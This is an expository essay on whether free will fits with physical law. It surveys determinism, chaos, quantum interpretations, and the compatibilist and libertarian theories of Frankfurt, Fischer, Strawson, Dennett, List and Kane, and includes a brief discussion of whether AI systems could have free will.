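# Free will and physical law: can a physical theory of consciousness make room for agency?

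## Determinism, chance and what free will is supposed to be

Free will is the kind of control over our choices that makes them up to us. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people have it, and since the rise of mathematical physics much of the argument has concerned the laws of nature. Human bodies are made of matter, which obeys physical laws. If those laws and the state of the world long before anyone was born determine how every particle moves, they also determine which word a person speaks next and whether she keeps a promise. If the laws leave some events to chance, it is still hard to see how chance could give her control over her choices.

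People consciously weigh their options, and this seems to them to affect what they do. Whether it does depends on how consciousness relates to physical processes in the brain, so theories of consciousness are as relevant to free will as theories of matter. In a few theories of consciousness, the free choice of a conscious observer is itself part of physics.

### One state, one future

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Its best-known illustration comes from *Essay on probabilities*, which the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace developed from a 1795 lecture. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at a single instant, and that can do the mathematics. For this intelligence, which later writers call Laplace's demon,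 Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a stricter definition of determinism. The world must have a well-defined state at each time, the laws must hold everywhere and always, and the state and the laws together must logically entail every later state. The state has to cover the whole world because light from a distant star can catch someone's eye and change what she does next. Ordinary causes don't guarantee their effects. Thirst and a football match on television may send a man to the fridge for a beer, but a phone call could stop him. His thirst also seems more like a reason he had than a threat to his freedom. The threat comes from the claim that the state of the world in 1900, plus the laws, entails that he gets the beer.

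The worry about free will doesn't depend on strict determinism. If new particles appeared at random, but only once in a thousand years within a thousand light-years, determinism would be false, but nobody would be any better off as an agent. Even Newton's mechanics, Laplace's own model, is not deterministic without exception. The philosopher John Norton described a frictionless dome where a ball at the top may stay at rest forever, or start to slide at any moment and in any direction, without violating Newton's laws. Other philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system.

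### Prediction and fate

Determinism concerns the laws of nature, known or unknown, while predictability depends on what a finite being can measure and compute. Many writers have treated the two as the same because Laplace's intelligence makes predictions. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, give the mathematician James Lighthill as an example. In a lecture for the three hundredth anniversary of Newton's *Principia*, Lighthill said that work on unstable systems after 1960 had refuted earlier claims about determinism, when it had actually refuted claims about prediction.

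Chaotic systems show the difference. One example is a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, no friction and perfectly elastic collisions. Each starting position and direction gives exactly one path. Two balls that start in almost the same direction stay close while they bounce off the straight sides, but each collision with the curved obstacle widens the gap, and after several of them the two paths no longer resemble each other.

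The planets behave in the same way, but more slowly. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 million kilometres after 100 million years, which is about the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The error grows roughly tenfold every ten million years, so an astronomer who measured the position ten times more precisely would gain only about ten million years of forecast, even though nothing in the calculation is random.

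In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses under Newtonian gravity. They ran each system forward until one body escaped, then ran it backward. Newton's equations work equally well in both directions, so a perfect calculation would return to its starting point. At ordinary computer precision, about half of the runs failed to return. The failing fraction *f* fell very slowly as precision increased, following the rule log₁₀ *f* = 0.029 log₁₀ *ε* + 0.15, where *ε* is the size of the error the calculation tolerates. For three giant black holes about a parsec (some three light-years) apart, an *ε* of 10⁻⁵¹ corresponds to an error of one Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary notions of distance to fail. At that precision,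 the rule gives a failing fraction of just under 5 percent. A follow-up, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), found a fraction of 30 percent for black holes with more angular momentum and about 50 percent for triples of dust grains.

Boekholt and colleagues call such systems "fundamentally unpredictable", but the equations they solved give one outcome for each exact starting point. The implications for determinism in nature depend on whether bodies have exact positions at scales below the Planck length. If they do not, the world lacks the exact state that the definition of determinism assumes.

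Predictability without determinism is possible too. If each radioactive atom decays by chance, a physicist can still forecast very accurately how much of a large lump will be left in a year. So although people often surprise one another, and their friends can often predict them, neither fact is evidence for or against determinism. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued that for some processes no number of observations could decide between a deterministic description and one that involves chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether the theorems he relied on support so strong a claim.

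Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Under determinism, by contrast, much of what happens depends on what people do. A sick woman may recover only because she calls a doctor, even if the past and the laws of nature already determine that she will call.

### Two things people mean by free will

When people say that a choice was up to them, they may mean either of two things. One is the ability to do otherwise, which is the power to choose differently at the time of the choice. The other is sourcehood, which is being the origin of one's action in the way that free will or responsibility requires.

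Being able to do otherwise and being the source of one's action usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. In an example of John Locke's, a man stays in a room because he enjoys the company, unaware that someone has locked the door. He could not have left, yet his staying still seems to come from him. A woman whose decision depends on a random event in her brain might well have done something else, but it is doubtful that she is the source of what she did. An argument about free will can easily go wrong by establishing one of these conditions and claiming the other.

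Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, is the incompatibilist view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Free-will scepticism is the view that people lack the free will needed to deserve praise or blame, whether or not determinism is true.

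The latest large survey of philosophers dates from 2020. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 59.2 percent of the 1,758 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 percent libertarianism and 11.2 percent "no free will". The rest were undecided, combined several views or rejected the question. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, compatibilism had risen from 59.1 to 62.8 percent and "no free will" had fallen from 12.2 to 10.0 percent. The labels fit the definitions only roughly, since someone can reject free will because she thinks determinism is true, without any opinion on what would follow if it were false. Compatibilists hold only that determinism would not rule out free will, so their view does not depend on whether physics shows determinism to be true.

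### Minds in a physical world

A physical theory of consciousness describes which physical processes accompany conscious experience and how the two are related. Some theories use only neuroscience and identify a type of brain activity, while others draw on fundamental physics and link consciousness to quantum events. The implications of such a theory for free will depend a good deal on how it treats two principles.

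Supervenience means that mental facts depend on physical facts, so that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If two people were physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings, they would share every thought and intention. The dependence runs one way, since two people can both want coffee while their brains differ in many details. Supervenience also does not by itself explain the mental facts. Allori and Bricmont recall Thomas Nagel's argument that knowing everything about a bat's brain would not tell anyone what it feels like to be a bat. A philosopher can accept that argument and still hold that a physically identical bat would feel the same.

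Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or a physical cause that fixes its probability. When someone raises an arm, nerve signals make the muscles contract, earlier signals cause those signals, and nothing outside physics is needed at any point in the chain. The clause about probability allows closure to hold in a world with chance, provided that physical causes set the odds. A mind outside physics would break closure if it moved a molecule in the brain, or if it shifted the odds of brain events away from their physical values.

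Closure and determinism are thus separate claims. A world in which immaterial souls followed strict laws, and moved bodies according to those laws, would be deterministic but not physically closed. Closure raises its own difficulty for agency, because it appears to leave a conscious decision with no causal role unless the decision is itself physical or acts through something physical. That difficulty would remain even if physicists established that the world contains chance.

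### What quantum mechanics leaves open

Many people believe that physicists have already established indeterminism. Quantum mechanics is the theory of atoms, light and matter at small scales. It describes a system by a quantum state, or wavefunction, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate the results of measurements. As long as nobody measures the system, its state changes smoothly and deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. The state can combine several possible results. An electron's state may combine "left" and "right", yet a detector finds the electron in only one place. In the textbook version of the theory, the state jumps during measurement to one that matches the result. Physicists call this jump the collapse.

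The Born rule gives the probability of each possible result as the square of the absolute value of its amplitude, a number attached to that result in the quantum state. If the amplitude for "left" is 0.6 and the amplitude for "right" is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. Out of a hundred electrons in this state, about 36 will turn up on the left, and nothing in the textbook theory determines which ones.

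Textbook quantum theory has one law for measurements and another for everything else, but no physical account of what makes something a measurement. The theories that try to fix this disagree about whether the world itself contains chance.

In spontaneous-collapse theories, chance is a basic feature of nature. A quantum state occasionally collapses at random, even without an observer, and the states of large objects collapse almost at once because these objects contain so many particles.

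The de Broglie–Bohm theory has no collapse and no chance. Particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction guides their motion. The wavefunction and the positions at one time fix everything that follows. Probabilities arise only because nobody knows the exact positions. If these start out distributed according to the Born rule, the equations preserve that distribution, and the theory yields the same predictions as the textbook version. Allori and Bricmont explain that finer instruments would not help an experimenter do better, since the instruments are subject to the same statistical spread. A Bohmian world would be fully determined, but its details would always be unpredictable to everyone inside it. The theory has two drawbacks. Each particle's velocity can depend on where all the others are at that instant, however distant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses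 David Wallace's criticism that the theory does not yet offer a replacement for the quantum field theories of modern particle physics. One attempt to extend it to those theories, by John Bell, reintroduces chance.

The many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, keeps only the Schrödinger equation. Every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The theory is deterministic as a whole, though an observer within one branch sees a result she could not have predicted.

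Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a survey by the journal *Nature* in 2025, with more than 1,100 responses, mainly from physicists:

| Approach | Is there chance in the laws? | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen (close to the textbook version) | Yes, at measurement | 36% |
| Epistemic (the state describes only knowledge) | No verdict on the underlying world | 17% |
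| Many-worlds | No | 15% |
| De Broglie–Bohm | No | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Yes | 4% |

Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct; the others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Since the interpretations broadly predict the same experimental results, the success of quantum mechanics in the laboratory does not refute determinism. Anyone who bases free will on quantum chance also assumes that one family of interpretations is correct.

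### The dilemma

Winning the bet might not help. Just before the passage about the vast intelligence, Laplace considers a will that acts in one situation and fails to act in another exactly like it. Its choice would be an effect without a cause. Laplace, following Leibniz, calls this "the blind chance of the Epicureans", after the ancient school that taught that atoms swerve at random.

The central dilemma about free will is that both determinism and chance seem to threaten it. If a choice is determined, the distant past and the laws of nature fix it. The agent controls neither, so the choice seems not to be up to her, and incompatibilists have developed this into a formal argument. If the choice is undetermined, it could go either way even if everything about her, including her character and reasons, stayed the same, so the result looks like luck. Allori and Bricmont imagine a writer with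 a 40 percent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 percent chance of typing another. The future is open, but the writer has no say in which sentence appears. Chance may therefore give an agent the ability to do otherwise, but it leaves it as doubtful as before that she is the source of her choice.

Compatibilists answer that a determined choice can be the agent's own if it comes from her desires, beliefs and intentions in the right way. Libertarians reply that an undetermined choice need not be an accident, and some of them deny that a person is just a complicated machine obeying laws. Many sceptics think both answers fail.

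## Compatibilism: free choice as a capacity that determinism leaves intact

People lose control over what they do when a jailer locks them up, a robber threatens them, or an addiction takes hold. Compatibilists point out that determinism is not another way of losing control. In a deterministic world, some people would be imprisoned and others would walk where they liked, and the difference would matter as much as in any other world. Compatibilists therefore look for the capacity that a prisoner or an addict lacks, and argue that a person can have it even if the past fixes her choices.

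### Doing what one wants

Thomas Hobbes gave the classical compatibilist account in *Leviathan* (1651). For Hobbes, a free man finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will or the desire to do, and nothing outside him blocks or forces him. It makes no difference where the desire came from. A woman who goes for a walk this morning because she wants to is free in Hobbes's sense, even if events before her birth determined that she would want to.

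David Hume and, in the twentieth century, A. J. Ayer answered the objection that she still could not have done anything else by arguing that "she could have stayed at home" means that she would have stayed at home if she had chosen to. That can be true in a deterministic world, since determinism only rules out a different choice after exactly the same past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains that this conditional analysis distinguishes what is in a person's power from what is not, such as flying over the rooftops, which the woman would have failed to do even if she had chosen to.

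Ordinary judgements about ability seem to support the compatibilist. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, imagines a member of a nudist club who stays dressed at dinner. If the other members complained, he could not seriously plead determinism, since he is awake, knows how to undress, and is not physically prevented from doing so. A phobia about exposing himself would be a better excuse, and incompatibilists take this as evidence for their own view. They argue that we excuse the man because something beyond his control made his behaviour inevitable, and that determinism would make all behaviour like that. Watson doubts this because few explanations that appeal to phobias are strictly deterministic, and people may excuse the man because of his incapacity, whether or not its effects were inevitable.

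Compulsion and mental illness pose a more serious problem for the classical definition itself. A person with psychosis may do exactly what she wants while she hallucinates, with nothing in her way, and yet hardly act of her own free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a girl called Danielle who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. The conditional analysis implies that she was able to pick up the blond puppy, because she would have done so if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to. The encyclopedia presents the analysis as refuted, although the philosopher Bruce Aune defended it against similar objections.

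The obstacle in these cases is inside the person, and Hobbes did not consider obstacles of that kind. Ayer came closer to identifying it in his description of the kleptomaniac: "Whatever he resolved to do, he would steal all the same." Deliberation affects whether an ordinary thief steals, but not whether a kleptomaniac does. This difference would exist even in a deterministic world, and later compatibilists have tried to say exactly what it is.

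### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson reprinted, bases the contrast on the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or take a drug. Many such desires never lead to action. Frankfurt calls the one that moves a person "all the way to action" her will.

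People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. The doctor has a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, but he has no wish to take the drug and may even make sure that he can't. Someone who wants to have the desire to concentrate on his work, by contrast, usually wants that desire to be his will, the desire that actually moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". It may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons.

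Three addicts with the same irresistible craving show how the theory works. The unwilling addict hates his craving, struggles against it and always loses. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may also have conflicting urges, but he does not care which is stronger. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

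Frankfurt separates having a free will from acting of one's own free will. A person has a free will if she is free to have whichever will she wants. None of the addicts has a free will, since they would act on the craving whichever will they wanted. But the willing addict takes the drug freely and of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by his desire for it. That desire is effective for two reasons, his addiction and his endorsement of it, and Frankfurt concludes that he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

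This structure does not require a gap in the laws of nature. Frankfurt sees no contradiction in forces beyond people's control determining whose wills are free. He also doubts that a gap would be worth having. Roderick Chisholm, a libertarian, held that in every free action the agent causes some event in the brain and nothing causes her to do so. Frankfurt replies that a rabbit might do the same whenever it moves a leg, and that Chisholm gives no reason to think a person would notice any difference between causing her movements this way and moving normally. Frankfurt thinks a good theory of free will should explain why people want it and why they deny it to animals.

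The main objection to the hierarchy is a regress. The unwilling addict's craving is alien to him even though it is his own desire, and his second-order desires could be alien to him too. Suppose he wants to be rid of the craving only because he fears his father's disapproval, and he despises himself for that fear. A third-order desire would have to settle whether he identifies with the second-order one, and the same doubt could arise about it. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the regress by committing himself decisively. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, he has already decided that no further question about his wants remains.

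Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just another desire, and has no special authority unless the person identifies with it. If so, identification explains why some second-order desires have this authority, whereas Frankfurt had hoped to use the hierarchy of desires to explain identification. The objection seems right, because Frankfurt's account now depends on the person identifying "decisively" with a desire, when it was supposed to depend on the orders of desire. Watson instead distinguishes wanting from valuing. On his account, an action is unfree when the agent's own motives prevent her from getting what she values most. Like Frankfurt's account, this does not require indeterminism. Watson admits that both accounts have trouble with people whose attitudes come from indoctrination, and sceptics have based manipulation arguments on such cases.

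### Responding to reasons

A kleptomaniac can know why he should not steal and steal anyway. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) make this failure to respond to reasons the centre of their theory. They distinguish regulative control, which requires real access to alternatives, from guidance control, which concerns only how an agent produces the action she actually performs. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. He calls his position semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility whether or not it is compatible with the ability to do otherwise.

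Part of the case for compatibilism rests on thought experiments that Frankfurt published in 1969, in which a bystander would force the agent to act if she wavered but never has to intervene. With the bystander there, she would do the same thing whatever reasons she had. Fischer and Ravizza therefore leave the bystander out and test the mechanism that actually produced her action, such as ordinary deliberation. They hold this kind of mechanism fixed, vary the reasons, and ask whether her choice would vary too.

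*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) sets out the conditions for guidance control. The mechanism must be *regularly receptive* to reasons, which means that there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it. These scenarios must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. The mechanism must also be *weakly reactive*, which means that in at least one such scenario she does otherwise for that reason. Finally, the mechanism must be her own.

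Suppose a woman in a shop thinks it over and slips a bottle of perfume into her bag. If a guard had been standing at the door, she would have realised, deliberating in the same way, that he would catch her. If she had known that the assistant would have to pay for missing stock, she would have seen another reason not to steal. So she is receptive to reasons, including moral ones. If she would have put the bottle back on seeing the guard, she is also reactive to them. She therefore meets both conditions even if there was no guard and the distant past determined that she would steal. A kleptomaniac of Ayer's kind might understand the danger equally well but take the perfume in every scenario, which would make him receptive but not reactive.

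The requirement of an understandable pattern excludes some odd cases. Todd and Tognazzini describe someone who buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars. He would recognise that 5 million dollars was too much, but not that 6 million was. He responds to a reason in one scenario, but he does not seem to understand prices. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who also passes the weakest test, though intuitively this is not enough to make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

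They demand much less of reactivity, with good reason. If responsible agents had to act on every sufficient reason they recognised, nobody who knowingly did wrong out of weakness would be to blame. They require only one possible scenario in which the mechanism reacts to a reason to do otherwise, arguing that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them. Compulsion shows why many critics have rejected this claim. A compulsive thief might stop only if an armed guard stared straight at him, but it hardly follows that he could have stopped out of concern for the shopkeeper. A defender might reply that terror triggers a different mechanism. The theory would then need a rule for deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and its definitions do not supply one.

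Ownership, the remaining condition, concerns how the agent came to have the mechanism. Fischer describes it as the result of moral education. As a child grows up, she comes to believe that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them with praise or anger. By acquiring these beliefs, she takes responsibility for the mechanisms she acts from and makes them her own. The theory therefore differs from Frankfurt's hierarchy, which depends only on the agent's desires at the time of action.

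Todd and Tognazzini found a gap in the receptivity condition. In their example, Tony slaps a woman to amuse his friends. He recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise this about her. Since nobody recognises reasons perfectly, his mechanism still seems to meet the condition, which makes him responsible for slapping her. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. If Fischer and Ravizza tightened the condition so that Tony failed it, he would also escape blame for slapping people whose pain he does recognise as a reason. One repair is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against what he does, but the meaning of "able" is open to dispute. Compatibilists can again explain it by what Tony would recognise in other scenarios using the same mechanism, while incompatibilists will ask whether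 he could have recognised the reason with the past exactly as it was.

Fischer also has to explain why guidance control is worth having if it does not let people change how things turn out. He compares acting freely to writing a sentence in the story of one's life, as a form of artistic self-expression. A sentence can express its author even if she could not have written a different one.

### Resentment and excuses

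Fischer's working hypothesis about what responsibility is comes from P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) claimed not to know what the thesis of determinism was, but thought he could show that it would not undermine responsibility. Earlier compatibilists had often defended blame and punishment by arguing that they improve behaviour. Strawson thought this was the wrong sort of basis and turned instead to what he called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which people have towards one another because they care about one another's intentions. If a man treads on someone's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt far more.

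People give up resentment for two kinds of reasons. They may learn that the man slipped or did not know her hand was there, so his action did not show a lack of goodwill. They still expect goodwill from him. Or they may learn that whoever did it is a small child or severely deranged. They then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. They can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but they cannot really quarrel with him.

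Strawson then argues that determinism would be no reason to give up resentment altogether. It would not imply that all injuries are accidents or honest mistakes, which would require universal goodwill. Nor could it imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal, since abnormality cannot be the universal condition. People might still decide, on theoretical grounds, to view everybody objectively all the time, but Strawson thinks human beings are incapable of living in the isolation this would bring. If they could choose, he adds, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true.

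The step about abnormality is the weakest in Strawson's argument. A deranged man is unusual, but people excuse him because there is something he cannot do. If determinism meant that nobody could ever act otherwise, everyone would have that inability, and it would not be abnormal. Strawson needs a separate argument that only incapacities that shut a person out of ordinary relationships matter. Reactive attitudes may also be an unreliable guide to responsibility. Watson recalls loathing an American Nazi he saw in a documentary, although he did not see the man as someone with whom moral dialogue was possible. R. Jay Wallace, who developed Strawson's approach in the 1990s, asks when it is *fair* to hold someone responsible, so his case does not rest on the mere fact that people do.

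### Competences worth wanting

Daniel Dennett thought much of the worry about determinism came from wanting the wrong kind of free will. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he wrote of the "varieties of free will worth wanting". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, explains that these do not include the power to break the laws of nature or control over everything that shaped one's character. A judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely wants to know whether he planned the crime or was sleepwalking. No defendant could pass a test that required him to have formed his own character from nothing.

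In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argued that free will is a set of competences that evolved. A human body consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of which he described as a mindless micro-robot. No cell chooses anything, but the whole organism can find its way through a complicated environment and adapt its behaviour. These abilities help it survive, so we would expect natural selection to produce them. A sceptic can accept all of this biology and still deny that these competences are enough for people to deserve praise and blame, because an account of how they evolved does not settle that question.

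Dennett sometimes denied that free will requires the ability to do otherwise. His example was Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly declared that he could do no other. Dennett still regarded Luther's stand as free. But the philosopher Christian List thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values, which Luther was not prepared to do.

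List accordingly includes alternatives among his three conditions for free will. An agent must have intentional agency, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, so that it could take more than one course of action. And it must have causal control, so that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. When List votes "yes" in a committee, his intention causes him to raise his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would also have raised it with the intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to be the cause in this sense, although the intention depends on the brain.

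List tests whether something meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with choices. Political scientists explain votes, and economists explain purchases, by assuming that people compare options and pick one. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the capacities are real, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett sometimes went further and defined an agent as anything whose behaviour one can usefully predict in this way. An incompatibilist can object that an economist's model of a shopper's options would predict her purchases just as well if she could only ever have bought what she did. List replies that the relevant alternatives exist at the level of psychology, even if physics allows only one future.

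List applies the same three conditions to AI systems. He argues that having mechanical parts does not disqualify them, since people consist of mindless cells, and neither does running deterministic algorithms. But he would not credit a thermostat or a simple chess computer with free will, because we can explain their behavior just as well without mentioning choice. A system would be a better candidate if it were so complex that the only practicable way to explain it was in terms of beliefs, goals and options. He cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of space and time, as evidence that such states may exist. Many systems act only when someone prompts them, which List compares to the dormant agency of a hibernating animal. He does not claim that any existing system has free will, and he thinks moral responsibility would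 also require a capacity for moral thought.

Consciousness is not one of the three conditions. List accepts that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing, could have free will in his sense. A conscious creature that never chose or controlled anything would lack it. If he is right, even a complete theory of consciousness might not address free will at all. Some philosophers disagree because they think only conscious beings can have beliefs or goals.

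## Libertarianism: free choice as one the past does not settle

Libertarians can accept most of what compatibilists say about jailers, robbers and addiction. Robert Kane, the most widely discussed libertarian of recent decades, does so in his undated *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, but he thinks people also want to be the ultimate creators of some of their purposes. A woman with this power has helped to make the values she acts on, at moments when the past left open what they would be.

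### Why an open future is not enough

An open future alone would not give her this power. Kane borrows an example from J. L. Austin, who imagined missing a three-foot putt because of a nervous twitch. If the twitch happened by chance, Austin could have holed the putt, but he hardly missed it freely. In Kane's own example, he wants coffee without cream, but a random event in his brain makes him press the button for coffee with cream. Kane then imagines a world full of such slips, in which God has fixed everyone's motives in advance. People there can often do otherwise, but only by accident, because they can never *will* anything else. Kane concludes that they lack free will, and that a free agent must sometimes be able to act in more than one way voluntarily, on purpose and for reasons.

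His other requirement concerns the source of an action. A person is *ultimately responsible* for what she does only if she is at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. If her character was enough to produce a choice, she must have helped to form that character through earlier choices. Those choices may have come from a still earlier character, and nobody has lived long enough for the series to go back forever. Kane infers that some of her choices had no sufficient cause, and he calls these *self-forming actions*. (Some sceptics start from a similar regress and infer that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.)

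Self-forming actions need not be common. Kane accepts that Martin Luther may have acted of his own free will even if he was unable to recant, as long as his character came partly from earlier struggles that could have gone either way.

Libertarians disagree about what causes a choice that the past does not settle. Some say nothing does, others that the agent's reasons cause it without guaranteeing it, and others that the agent herself is the cause.

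### Choices without causes

Carl Ginet argues in *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?* (2014) that a free action cannot have a cause. If earlier events caused a choice, even by a process that might not have produced it, he thinks chance would determine whether the choice occurred. Earlier libertarians had a simpler reason for this view. Until the twentieth century, philosophers generally assumed that causes guarantee their effects, so anyone who thought free choices were undetermined had to think they were uncaused.

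Ginet then has to explain how an uncaused event can be something a person does. He starts from simple mental acts, such as silently saying a word or willing one's arm to push. These have what he calls an "actish" quality: to the person, it is "as if I make it occur" (quoted on the website Information Philosopher). Ginet does not believe that she really causes her volition. When she opens a door, the volition causes her arm to push, and the push causes the door to move. The volition itself has no cause, so the indeterminism is at the very start of the action. She controls the volition simply because it is her own act and nothing else determines it. Stewart Goetz also holds that free choices are uncaused, and in *Libertarian Choice* (1997) he describes choosing as the exercise of a mental power.

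The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* raises two main objections to Ginet's view. One is that, as Ginet admits, stimulating a person's brain could produce an event with the actish quality even if she had no desire or intention to act. He can say that this would not be a *free* action, since the stimulation caused it, but it is hard to see it as her action at all.

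The other objection concerns reasons. Suppose a woman wants her glasses, which are in a room where a friend is asleep. She would also like to wake him for company, though she knows he needs the rest. She goes in. Most philosophers would say she went in to get her glasses only if her desire for them caused her to go in. Ginet says it is enough that, as she enters, she remembers this desire and intends her action to satisfy it. But suppose she has that intention, and her wish for company is really what made her get up. She would then be wrong about why she went in. People do deceive themselves this way, and Ginet's account seems to rule this out.

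### Kane's businesswoman

Event-causal libertarians avoid this problem by holding that reasons cause choices. A reason, like other everyday causes, might produce a decision without guaranteeing it. The simplest theory of this kind takes a good compatibilist account and adds that the agent's reasons do not determine her decision, so until she makes it, there is some chance that she won't.

Kane gives a more elaborate version, in which a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She thinks she ought to stop and call for help, but she is ambitious and feels she can't miss the meeting. Kane suggests that a conflict like this creates chaos in the brain, so that tiny undetermined events in individual neurons can affect the outcome.

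He then supposes that she has two networks of neurons, each with impulses circulating in feedback loops. Her moral reasons for stopping feed into one network and her ambitions into the other. If the activity in either network reaches a certain threshold, she has made the corresponding choice. But the networks are connected, and each creates noise in the other. Her desire to get to the meeting makes it uncertain whether her effort to choose to help will succeed, and her desire to help interferes with the opposite effort in the same way.

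Kane compares this to solving a mathematical problem against background noise. The noise may leave it undetermined whether you will find the answer, but if you concentrate and find it, you solved the problem. The businesswoman is in effect working on two problems at once. Whether she stops to help or walks on, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own. Austin, by contrast, was trying only to hole the putt. Kane relies on this difference to answer the charge that undetermined choices are mere luck.

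People do not notice themselves making two efforts at once. Kane replies that the businesswoman is aware only of a difficult decision, and that the efforts happen outside her awareness, much as the brain processes different kinds of information in parallel during perception. Trying to do two incompatible things also seems irrational. Kane agrees that it usually is, for instance when someone has already decided to open a jammed door. But the businesswoman has not yet decided what she wants, and both motives are part of who she is, so he thinks it reasonable for her to give each choice "a fighting chance".

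The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more basic difficulty that an effort can make the resulting choice free only if the effort is itself free. Kane says that the woman is responsible for her efforts partly because her earlier free choices shaped the motives behind them. But a child making a first self-forming choice has no earlier free choices to shape those motives, and the regress that self-forming actions were supposed to stop seems to return with the efforts.

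Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, gave up the idea that the efforts happen simultaneously. He now uses Peter van Inwagen's example of a thief, John, who is deciding whether to rob a church poor box. John badly needs the money but knows it is meant for other people in need. At some point his thoughts incline him towards stealing, and he makes an effort to choose it. His moral qualms create the indeterminism that may defeat this effort. If it fails, John has not yet chosen either way, and he may go on deliberating until a later effort to choose one option succeeds.

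This is easier to believe than two efforts at once, but it limits what the indeterminism can do. At any moment, the indeterminism affects only whether John makes the choice he already inclines to, and that inclination depends on the thoughts and memories that have come to him so far. If they always inclined him to steal, he could steal now, steal later or never make up his mind, but he could not decide to be honest. Kane therefore needs failed efforts to lead, at least sometimes, to a real change of mind.

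Kane also rejects the label "event-causal" for his theory. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally. According to Kane, his letting go lacks guidance by the agent as a whole, a complex system that steers its own processes towards a goal and corrects errors on the way. Kane accepts that this kind of control could exist in a deterministic world, and that compatibilists need it too.

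### Chance before the decision

Chance could also act earlier, by affecting which considerations occur to someone who is still deliberating. Daniel Dennett sketched such a model for libertarians in 1978, though he did not think free will required indeterminism. For example, a man might be deciding whether to buy a house. In the first stage, considerations come to mind, and it is partly a matter of chance whether he remembers that the street floods. In the second stage, he weighs whatever has occurred to him, and his judgement may fully determine his decision. Even then, he might have decided differently given the same past, because different considerations might have occurred to him.

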